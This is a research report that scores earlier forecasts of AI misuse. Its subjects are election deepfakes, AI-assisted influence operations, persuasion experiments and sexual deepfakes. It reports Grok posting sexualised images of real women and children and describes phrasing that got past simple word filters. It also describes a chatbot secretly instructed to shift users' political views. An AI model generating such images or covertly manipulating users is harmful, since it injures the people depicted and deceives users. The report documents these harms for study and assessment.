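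Security companies gain customers when people are alarmed, and other writers repeat their figures for years. *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper on a chatbot that keeps scammers talking, cites a magazine article whose headline linked ChatGPT to a 1,265% rise in phishing emails. The number came from SlashNext, an email-security company. It measures the growth in phishing emails, not how many of them a chatbot wrote.

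A worse example is in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026), a survey of research. It reprints the firm Cybersecurity Ventures' claim that language models helped to produce 2% of malicious software in 2021 and 50% in 2025. The survey presents these figures as a measured trend, but the 2025 figure was a projection, and the 2021 figure implies about 1.7 million detections in the year before ChatGPT came out. Investigators can seldom tell from a malicious file whether a model helped to write it, so nobody could have measured either share.

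### Courts and surveys

Court records contain few cases of AI misuse, but those are the best documented. A case appears only if the police identify a suspect within their reach and a prosecutor brings charges. Even then, the records may not mention AI, because the prosecutor has to prove that the accused deceived somebody and usually doesn't need to prove which software helped. Court records therefore undercount AI misuse, and they lag, since a fraud from 2022 may not come to trial for years. The type of court document also matters. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe a claim in a pending lawsuit as an allegation, and to keep doing so after a settlement in which nobody admitted wrongdoing. Only a formal finding by a court or regulator can be stated as fact.

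Victim surveys reach people who never went to the police. Researchers ask a sample of the public what has happened to them and scale up the answers. This works well for burglary because people know when their house has been burgled, but victims of AI misuse often don't know what happened. A fraud victim can only guess whether software wrote the messages, and the subject of a sexual deepfake may never learn that it exists.

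Mistaken reports can also distort survey estimates of rare crimes. Suppose that 5 people in a sample of 1,000 have lost money to a cloned voice, and that 1% of the other 995 wrongly believe they have. The survey will count about 15 victims, three times the true number. Surveys can therefore overestimate rare, much-discussed misuses and underestimate common ones that victims don't notice.

### When a count rises but misuse does not

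Walker and colleagues reported that the AI Incident Database held more than 500 incidents in 2023. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) puts the total at over 750 by September 2024. The actual number of incidents may have grown that fast, but journalists may also have written more about AI, or editors may have found more time to add old cases. The total alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

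The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and 1,008,597 in 2025. It did not count references to AI in 2024. If they made up the same 2.2% of complaints as in 2025, the count would have risen 17%, from about 19,060 to 22,364, entirely because complaints of every kind increased. A headline about 3,300 more AI crimes would then be accurate but misleading. Dividing by all complaints removes the error, because the share is 2.2% in both years.

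If news coverage had also made victims twice as likely to mention AI in 2025, the 2024 count would have been only about 9,530, and the rise would be 135%. Dividing by all complaints would still remove the 17%, but the share would double from 1.1% to 2.2% even though the criminals behaved exactly as before. A denominator corrects for more reporting in general, but not for victims becoming more alert to AI. Correcting for that requires examining a sample of the messages themselves, as the spam study did.

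For elections, AI fakes should be measured as a share of all the fakes in circulation, including crude ones made without AI. If fact-checkers debunk 100 fakes in one election, 5 of them made with AI, and 300 in the next, 15 of them made with AI, the number of AI fakes has tripled but AI's share is still 5%. The Purdue collection includes fakes made with and without AI, but its researchers began with stories about deepfakes, so AI's share in it will be too high. The complete archive of a fact-checking organisation is a better source for calculating the share.

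The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* corrects for the growth in news about AI by comparing each theme's share of coverage, but a theme's share can also fall because journalists lose interest in it. Aviation is the usual model for doing this properly, but nobody has an equivalent of passenger miles for deepfakes. Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database.

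### What a missing record is worth

The lack of any record of a misuse is evidence that it didn't happen only to the extent that someone would have noticed and recorded it. Suppose journalists or fact-checkers would document 95 out of 100 viral fake videos of a national leader. A scorer who starts with a 50% chance that there was such a video, and finds no record after a proper search, should lower that chance to about 5%. If only 5 in 100 cases of AI-written phishing would leave a public record, finding nothing after the same search lowers the chance from 50% only to about 49%. These percentages are invented, but a viral fake of a national leader really is more likely to be documented than AI-written phishing.

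The spam study shows how much a hidden misuse can grow before anyone counts it. One of its researchers told Columbia Engineering that most earlier discussion of AI-written spam had been anecdotal. Few records existed before the study because few people had measured the problem. Only 803 of the FBI's 191,561 phishing complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, which reflects what victims can see more than what criminals do.

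Drone attacks are mostly easy to detect because neighbours, hospitals and the press notice explosions, but they can't tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target. A lack of reports is good evidence that a city has had no drone attack, but much weaker evidence that no drone used elsewhere in a war chose its own target. Visibility also depends on the place. A fake that circulates in private chat groups in a country with a censored press might leave as little trace as a phishing email.

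A lack of records is the weakest evidence that misuse had not happened by the first checking date, the end of February 2023. Walker and colleagues began collecting cases in June 2023, the developers' reports became regular only in 2024, and the FBI had no AI category until 2025. Scorers therefore depend largely on cases reconstructed later for that date. They should assign each case to the date when it happened, even if it became public years later.

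### Which source settles which stage

The higher the stage, the more a source has to establish.

| Stage | What settles it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1: researchers only | The published demonstration, plus a search for malicious cases that found none | A warning that criminals could do it |
| 2: first malicious case | A court's or regulator's finding, an official investigation, a developer's report on its own model, or two established news organisations with separate evidence | A database entry alone, or a detection tool's verdict alone |
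| 3: routine | Three cases within a year that each meet the test for stage 2, by unrelated attackers | A rising total in a database |
| 4: harm at scale | An official or scholarly count of victims or losses, plus separate evidence that the attackers used AI | A security company's estimate |

Under this rule, the scorer uses the incident databases to find cases, then has to read the court filings and news reports they lead to, which can settle a question. The warning about detection tools comes from Atherton and McGregor, who advise that a tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that AI made a recording.

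No source should settle a question in which it has a stake. This applies to security companies and, less obviously, to Europol, which helped write the 2020 report on malicious uses of AI and would be judging its own forecast. Europol's assessments can still support a verdict on that report if the decisive evidence comes from elsewhere. A developer can settle whether an attacker used its model, but not how much damage followed.

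The scorer should mark each uncertain verdict to show whether it is probably too high or too low. For hidden misuses, the scorer should write "at least" before the stage, because further searching can only raise it. Where good sources disagree about whether the attackers used AI, the scorer should give both stages, lower first, and call the verdict disputed. If a thorough search finds no record of a visible kind of misuse, the scorer can write "no case found" and list the places and languages searched.

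## Checking the forecasts of faked video and audio in politics

Some of the period's most dramatic forecasts were about elections. These are among the easier ones to check, because every election produces a result on a known date.

### What forecasters expected

Chesney and Citron set out the main forecast in *Deep Fakes*. They worried most about damaging fakes released just before an election, with enough time to spread but too little for the victim to disprove them. They called an election a decisional chokepoint, a short period in which people make a choice they can't take back. Their example was the French election of 2017, when Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and published many. The operation failed, partly because it was careless and partly because Macron's staff had planted false documents in their own systems. Chesney and Citron imagined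 a better-run version with a deepfake of Macron, and concluded that such attacks were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

Another prediction was a "liar's dividend". Once people know that software can fake a recording, a politician caught on a genuine one can call it a deepfake, and some voters will believe the denial. This dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, including through warning campaigns.

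Neither forecast has a deadline, so neither can be scored worse than "not yet". In January 2019, the US intelligence agencies made a narrower forecast, that adversaries would "probably" attempt to use deepfakes or similar technology against the United States and its allies. As the 2020 election approached, some journalists went further and described a fake video deciding the presidency.

Tim Hwang, who had bet against a disruptive deepfake in 2018, disagreed with most of this. In *Deepfakes*, a paper for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, Hwang (2020) repeated his 2018 argument that propagandists had little reason to abandon cheap methods. A state-of-the-art deepfake could take up to eight processors costing several thousand dollars each, whereas slowing down a clip of Nancy Pelosi to make her seem drunk took no special equipment. He expected apps to make simple deepfakes common,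 but he thought this would also help detection by giving researchers more examples to train detectors on.

In his assessment for CSET the same year, Hwang concluded that detection could keep crude deepfakes "largely at bay". He expected the greater threat over time to come from skilled groups that built their own models and held a fake back for a critical moment. He also warned that deepfakes might distract people from other uses of machine learning, such as swarms of false identities that could converse believably with real users.

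### From 2018 to February 2023

No deepfake is known to have decided an election in 2018 or 2020. Hwang wrote in 2020 that he was surprised by how little propagandists had used the technology. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that the fears voiced before the 2020 US election had not come true, and that similar alarms had followed the release of new AI tools in 2019, 2023 and 2024.

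AI did play a minor role in propaganda, but nothing close to a fabricated speech by a president. In December 2019 Facebook removed a network of accounts, some of which used AI-made portraits as profile pictures. Such portraits are cheap to produce, and they are useful to propagandists because there is no original photograph that anyone could find by searching.

The first well-known attempt to deceive people with a fabricated speech came in March 2022, about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers put a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelenskyy on a Ukrainian television channel's website, in which he seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Chesney and Citron had listed deception in wartime among the likely uses of deepfakes, so they were right about the type of attack. The harm they feared did not follow, because Zelenskyy was able to answer with a video of his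 own the same day.

This video only weakly supports the intelligence agencies' forecast, because Ukraine isn't a treaty ally of the United States and nobody has proved who made the fake. The forecast was therefore unproven at the first checking date.

### Slovakia and New Hampshire

The closest match to Chesney and Citron's election scenario happened in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake. Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the last 48 hours before voting, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points.

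To create that gap by moving voters directly from one party to the other, the recording would have had to move about 2.5% of everyone who voted. Nobody has shown whether it did, but the case remains the best argument that a fake might already have affected an election.

The second case came in January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, when automated phone calls used an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice to ask people not to vote. The US Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the calls played a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. At most, AI made the recording less expensive to produce. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that many people believed the president was calling them personally to tell them not to vote.

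In both cases, the timing of the attack matched Chesney and Citron's forecast. Both attackers used audio, which is easier to fake than video because listeners have no face to check against the words.

### Counting the fakes of 2024

The 2024 elections were a good test of the forecasts made from 2018 to 2020, though they came later than some of the forecasts implied. About half the world's population lived in countries with major elections that year, and many people expected trouble. The review *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

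Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections to see whether the maker meant to deceive. In 39 cases they found no such intent. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government retaliation. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes in a year of elections around the world.

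For each deceptive case, the two researchers also estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

They also compared deepfakes with "cheap fakes", which are footage cut, slowed down or falsely captioned with ordinary tools. In the US campaign, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made ones, so AI accounted for roughly one fake in eight. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one, which puts AI's share below 5%. This strongly supports Hwang's forecast about cheap methods, at least up to 2024.

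Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the database may have missed many cases. The German Marshall Fund's similar list, which began a few months earlier, has 133 entries. But the main finding would still hold unless the missing fakes were both more numerous and more effective than the ones that made the news. The cost estimates are a less reliable guide to the future because they cover one fake at a time, and a propagandist who wants a thousand versions in ten languages saves much more by using AI.

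Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, followed elections as they happened. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they counted 16 confirmed viral cases in the British general election. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, submitted to Parliament, Stockwell reported no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He explained that there was little such material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed it often agreed with it already. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that the institute's researchers found far more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign than elsewhere, although they still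 called the amount moderate.

Foreign governments took part too. Russian-linked networks put xenophobic AI-made images on Facebook during the British campaign, according to Stockwell. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, deepfake videos promoted a hoax "secret history" of the departing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Carr and Köhler (2024) note in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, a Munich Security Conference paper, that Microsoft called this China-based operation its first confirmed case of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election. Britain is an American ally, so the intelligence agencies' modest forecast had come true beyond doubt by the middle of 2024, more than five years after they made it.

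### What happened in Taiwan and India

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why there were so few cases. For *Generative Propaganda*, they held 55 interviews with 72 people. In Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who try to stop propaganda. In India, just after the vote in June, they also spoke to people who make political content, such as consultants and influencers.

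The people trying to stop propaganda had expected deceptive attacks on candidates but saw relatively few. Many pieces by Indian creators praised a candidate, and the creators often made their use of AI obvious, through cartoonish images or labels, because an obvious fake carries less risk of a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. Hwang, by contrast, thought that cost and difficulty held people back, and those obstacles were disappearing by 2024. Legal and social risks don't disappear when software improves, though they restrain a consultant in Mumbai much more than a foreign intelligence service.

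The interviews also revealed uses of AI that are left out of deepfake counts. Propagandists used AI to reword one message many times so that the copies looked like the opinions of different people, a practice called AIPasta. They also used it to translate messages and tailor them to narrow audiences. These findings call for some caution because Indian creators had reason to describe their own work as harmless, and the researchers in Taiwan spoke only to recipients of the propaganda.

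### The 2025 elections and the US midterms

By late 2025 the pattern was shifting. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) described fakes used for financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk, and noted that some political parties were making the problem worse.

Campaigns became major producers of AI-made ads in the US midterms of November 2026. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 164 ads made with AI, with an estimated $80 million spent on them. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported that a month later the total had passed 200 ads and $100 million. That spending was about 1% of the more than $10 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on advertising. Raw Story's *GOP goes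 wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported more than 220 AI-made ads, most of which did not tell voters about the AI.

One ad came from the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It appears to show his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, sitting at a desk and rewriting the Book of Genesis. The scene is invented, but the lines are based on remarks Talarico made, and a notice about AI appears after 20 seconds. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes another ad, which shows a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

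The forecasters had mostly pictured saboteurs who hid their identity and struck at the last minute. These ads ran for months under the sponsors' own names, and the victims had plenty of time to respond. A scorer would have to watch each ad to decide whether it is misuse, because an obvious, labelled caricature resembles a political cartoon, while an unlabelled scene that voters take for real footage does not. The published totals measure ads and money and were compiled before the vote on 3 November, so they can't show whether the ads changed any result.

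Tests run before the 2026 US midterms raise doubts about Hwang's confidence in detection. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. Chatbots aren't dedicated detection tools, so this doesn't show that detection is impossible. But they are the tools ordinary voters have to hand, and Hwang's forecast depended on detectors reaching ordinary people as quickly as the tools for making fakes did.

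### AI-written influence campaigns

Propagandists have gotten more everyday help from AI text than from AI video. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian group used a made-up person to run a fake research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and it also seems to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the local staff wrote much of the institute's published research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts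 Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mainly used it to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI mostly did not see them creating campaign material.

The Iranian group relied on AI more heavily. It used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 articles under their names, which it placed in small and medium-sized outlets. AI saved the group time, but a few fluent writers could have done the same work without it.

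NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns using fake social media accounts. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write but not cheaper to distribute. The operators also claimed that one false story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament, but they did so in reports to their bosses, where they had reason to exaggerate.

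### Can AI change votes?

These cases don't show whether AI-written propaganda persuades anyone. Two sets of experiments from 2026 do, and at first sight they contradict each other.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI and rated the proposal again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than members of the public and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It also moved opinion 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, although the debaters had researched the topics and stood to win up to £1,000.

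The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent hours practising against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The researchers also found that people who had chatted with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, and those who had chatted with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

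Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. To keep its gains, a campaign would have to hold such conversations close to election day or repeat them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these ended the study with a single openly persuasive conversation. The secret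 campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In votes on a basic income proposal, the effect was about 1 percentage point for the secret campaign and 21 for the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the target group had seen a mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to every user's screen. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. But rarity explains only a factor of about two, because about half of the group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot followed its secret instructions and argued its side. Those people still moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A short aside seems to persuade much less than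 a full discussion. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical secret conversation and 212 in the open one.

The two results are compatible because AI is very persuasive when someone sits through an argument with it, but people rarely do so unless a researcher pays them. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may understate what a determined company could achieve, because their instructions were restrained and they didn't train the model to persuade. But a pushier chatbot would also be easier to detect. Even the restrained instructions led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending.

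### Did the forecasters exaggerate?

There is a strong case that early forecasts overstated the effect of faked video and audio on election results. Chesney and Citron thought a decisive fake was only a matter of time, but eight years later nobody has proved that one decided an election. In 2024, cheap fakes, which are made without AI, were far more common than deepfakes, and the deepfakes mostly reached people who already agreed with their message.

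"No conclusive evidence" is a weaker finding than it sounds. The basic income experiment, with 2,566 people answering the final survey, estimated the secret campaign's effect on votes at 1 point, but the statistical margin ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Researchers who study a real election have no control group and usually don't know who saw the fake, so they could easily miss an effect big enough to decide a close race. Stockwell also warned that local elections are more exposed, because fewer fact-checkers watch them and voters may be more open-minded about the candidates. The lack of known cases is therefore much weaker evidence for local elections.

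Defenders of the early warnings reply that the main damage is to trust, and there is some evidence for this. Stockwell found voters who could not tell whether genuine election material was real. During the British campaign, people accused a real candidate of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received abuse. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a genuine photograph of a Kamala Harris rally, which is close to the liar's dividend as Chesney and Citron described it. As the midterms approached, Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' concern that voters would start doubting what is real.

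It is much harder to say how large this damage is, because trust in the news had been falling for other reasons, including political polarisation and the collapse of newspapers' income, and there is no similar country without deepfakes to compare against. Warnings about deepfakes may also reduce trust by themselves. The voters who doubted the British candidate had learned to suspect a deepfake without having been deceived by one, and Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI for creating the conditions in which such theories spread.

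The forecast about trust is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Researchers could do so by counting, each year, the genuine recordings and photographs that public figures dismiss as AI-made, and by testing how many people believe the denials. Until then, the liar's dividend belongs at stage 2, with documented cases but no measure of harm.

Hwang's forecasts were more accurate than most, but not on every point. He was right that crude methods would dominate and that simple deepfakes would become easy to make. The seven invented Iranian journalists also seem to support his warning about false identities. His forecast that skilled groups with custom-built models would become the greater threat has little support so far. The Russian and Iranian operators used a publicly available chatbot, and the best-funded deepfakes on record in American politics came from campaigns that identified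 themselves as the source.

### Stages for four scenarios

Four of the 19 scenarios in the 2018 report belong here, each with a strict and a lenient grade.

The Zelenskyy video meets the lenient reading and puts the fabricated video and audio scenario at stage 2 by February 2023. The scenario then reached stage 3 within a year, since the fakes of Šimečka, Tsai and Biden appeared within about four months of one another and there is no sign that the same people made them. No case clearly meets the strict reading, which requires at least 2 million views.

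**Personalised disinformation.** Brundage and colleagues described voters in swing districts receiving individually tailored messages. In early 2023 the closest match was ZeroFox's experiment with tailored tweets, which had nothing to do with voting. On a strict reading, the persuasion experiments of 2026 support stage 1. Daepp and colleagues' interviews support stage 2 on a lenient reading, but the tailoring they describe was for narrow groups, and interviews are weaker evidence than a regulator's finding.

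**Automated influence campaigns.** The heading suggests any propaganda campaign that AI helps to run. On that reading, Facebook's 2019 discovery was a first case, and the scenario is now at stage 3, because OpenAI has reported on Chinese-linked operations as well as Russian and Iranian ones. The text under the heading describes a narrower scenario, in which AI analyses social networks to identify influential people, whom propagandists then bribe or deceive. Neither of the October 2026 operations is known to have worked that way. But targets would seldom know how they were chosen, so the strict grade should be marked "at least".

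In the flooding of information channels, bots produce so much noise that people struggle to find real information. Language models could already write such noise in early 2023, but there was no known malicious case. The Iranian group's mass commenting is enough for stage 2 on a lenient reading. The strict reading requires that it made real information harder to find, which nobody has shown.

| Scenario | February 2023, strict | February 2023, lenient | December 2026, strict | December 2026, lenient | AI's contribution |
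|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated video and audio | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Cost-saving |
| Personalised disinformation | 0 | 1 | At least 1 | At least 2, on weak evidence | Cost-saving |
| Automated influence campaigns | At least 1 | 2 | At least 1 | 3 | Cost-saving, sometimes incidental |
| Flooding of information channels | 1 | 1 | At least 1 | At least 2 | Cost-saving |

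## Checking the forecasts of sexual deepfakes and fraud by impersonation

People have mainly used deepfakes to make sexual images of women without their consent and, less often, to steal money by posing as someone the victim trusts. From 2018 to 2020, forecasters wrote more about impersonation, although sexual deepfakes were already common and there were few documented cases of fraud.

### Who saw the sexual images coming

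Two years after the Reddit videos that gave deepfakes their name, the Dutch company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as at the end of 2018. About 96% were pornographic, and Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, presumed that the people shown had not consented. Deeptrace sold detection tools, but its figure is more reliable than most vendors' estimates because it counted videos on public websites, where other people could check them.

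None of the 19 scenarios in the 2018 report concerns sexual images. Timing explains part of this, because the Oxford workshop took place months before the Reddit videos appeared, and the report came out about two months after journalists first wrote about them. Still, the report includes a scenario about fabricated video, and the only victims it mentions are state leaders.

Chesney and Citron did better. They discussed harm to individuals before harm to society, with fake sex videos and blackmail among their main examples. They deserve little credit for foresight because such videos already existed, but anyone who followed their priorities would have focused on the right harms.

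The UCL workshop ranked deepfakes first, but the university's examples were criminals discrediting a public figure or posing as a couple's son or daughter on a video call to ask for money. The experts were right about the technology but mostly wrong about who the victims would be, partly because they rated crimes on profit as well as harm.

### How the tools became a business

FakeApp needed hundreds of photographs and a lot of time. By 2020 one photograph was enough, and Bateman pointed out that someone could therefore automate fake pornography from a single social media picture of each victim. This was already happening. In June 2019 a developer released DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. He withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. In 2020 Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, reported on a Telegram bot that did the same thing and whose users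 had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women. One company's count isn't enough to settle stage 4, but the misuse was clearly routine more than two years before February 2023.

Such "nudify" services are now a small industry. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, cite one study of 20 websites and another of 29 apps. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that the biggest sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the European Union. These figures show demand for the services but don't count victims, since one user may visit many times.

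### Schools, children and surveys

In September 2023 mothers in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, discovered that boys had used a nudify app on pictures of more than 20 local girls. A juvenile court put 15 schoolchildren on probation for a year. A similar case at a New Jersey high school became public that autumn. In South Korea, the state's support centre for victims of digital sex crimes helped 1,384 people with cases of synthesised or edited sexual images in 2024, up from 423 the year before.

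Surveys suggest there are far more victims than any list of cases shows. Umbach and colleagues questioned more than 16,000 people in ten countries for a 2024 study, and 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About 6% said that someone had made deepfake nudes of them, and one in eight knew a victim. UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the previous year. These estimates could be too high or too low, as with any survey of a rare and often hidden crime.

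The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down, identified 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. More searching could explain some of that 260-fold rise, but hardly all of it, and video generators improved greatly in the same year. Very little of this abuse shows up in police complaints. Only 214 of the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 concerned crimes against children.

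### The Grok case

Until recently an abuser had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. Fontana and colleagues explain that Elon Musk's xAI reduced these steps to one in December 2025, when it let its chatbot Grok edit pictures on the social network X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok posted the result in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. By 3 January, the Grok account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", Fatimah reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026).

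Several groups counted the images:

- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and about four in five of those people looked like women.
- The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of them sexualised women.
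- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, this gives about 3 million.

The last group also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, as Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by about a fifth either way. None of these totals measures how many images were non-consensual, because a picture doesn't show whether its subject agreed. But they are large enough that the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes some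 of the worst public examples, including a bikini added to the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed. It also reports the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

X restricted the feature on 14 January, though the separate app could reportedly still be used to undress real people in images. Fontana and colleagues then collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and analysed roughly 50,000 in which it had produced an image. Using an AI model with human checks, they found that in about 3% of these, or 1,500 conversations, a user had asked for and received a sexualised picture of a real person. Not all of the drop from the January figures can be credited to X, because this study counted a narrower category than all sexualised images. But the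 abuse continued throughout the five weeks.

The breakdown of the requests shows why a filter on the word "undress" would not have been enough. About 60% of the abusive conversations included a request to make the picture more revealing, 54% a request to change the person into a sexualised outfit, and 42% a request to remove clothing. Private individuals made up 23% of the targets, almost as many as celebrities, at 24%. About 81% of the targets looked like women.

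Skilled editors could fake a nude photograph long before 2017, but the typical abuser in these cases, a schoolboy or a bored user of X, lacked that skill and needed AI.

### Women in politics, and the new laws

Sexual deepfakes also depict politicians, which the forecasts about elections mostly overlooked. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography", including 46 women, or about one in six female members. Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated images online at the time, which is about 3% of female members. Another 22 had a page that placed a link to a nudify app beside their biography or portrait. For many of the rest, search engines still listed a page whose content was gone or may never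 have existed.

Lawmakers acted years after the misuse became routine. According to Shultz and colleagues, Britain and the United States now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but the EU has set no fixed deadline. Instead, since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Under an exception described in the European Parliament's press notice *AI Act*, a provider may sell a system that could make such images if it has adequate safeguards against doing so.

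On the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy. Their main safeguard seemed to be a box where users confirm that they have consent. He and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph, to avoid using a real person's. None rejected it, and six produced a nude for free.

Earlier rules don't give much reason for optimism. Fontana and colleagues cite a study that found activity on three forums where people trade these images did not fall after a new American law. In another study they cite, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X and none were removed within three weeks, though copyright complaints got images removed quickly. The EU's rule targets the tools rather than the images, so it may work better, but it is too new to judge.

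### What Bateman expected from financial deepfakes

Jon Bateman's paper of July 2020 is easier to score than most warnings because he compared each of his ten scenarios with the methods criminals already used for the same purpose. In February of that year he had discussed deepfakes with more than 30 experts. Some considered them a top-tier threat to trust in finance, and others thought banks would adapt easily. Bateman judged that the threat was low at the time and that the open question was how fast it would grow.

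Four scenarios involved private contact with a victim: identity theft, impostor scams, extortion and payment fraud against companies. The other six involved fakes meant for a wide audience, mostly to move share prices, start a run on a bank, crash a market or mislead regulators.

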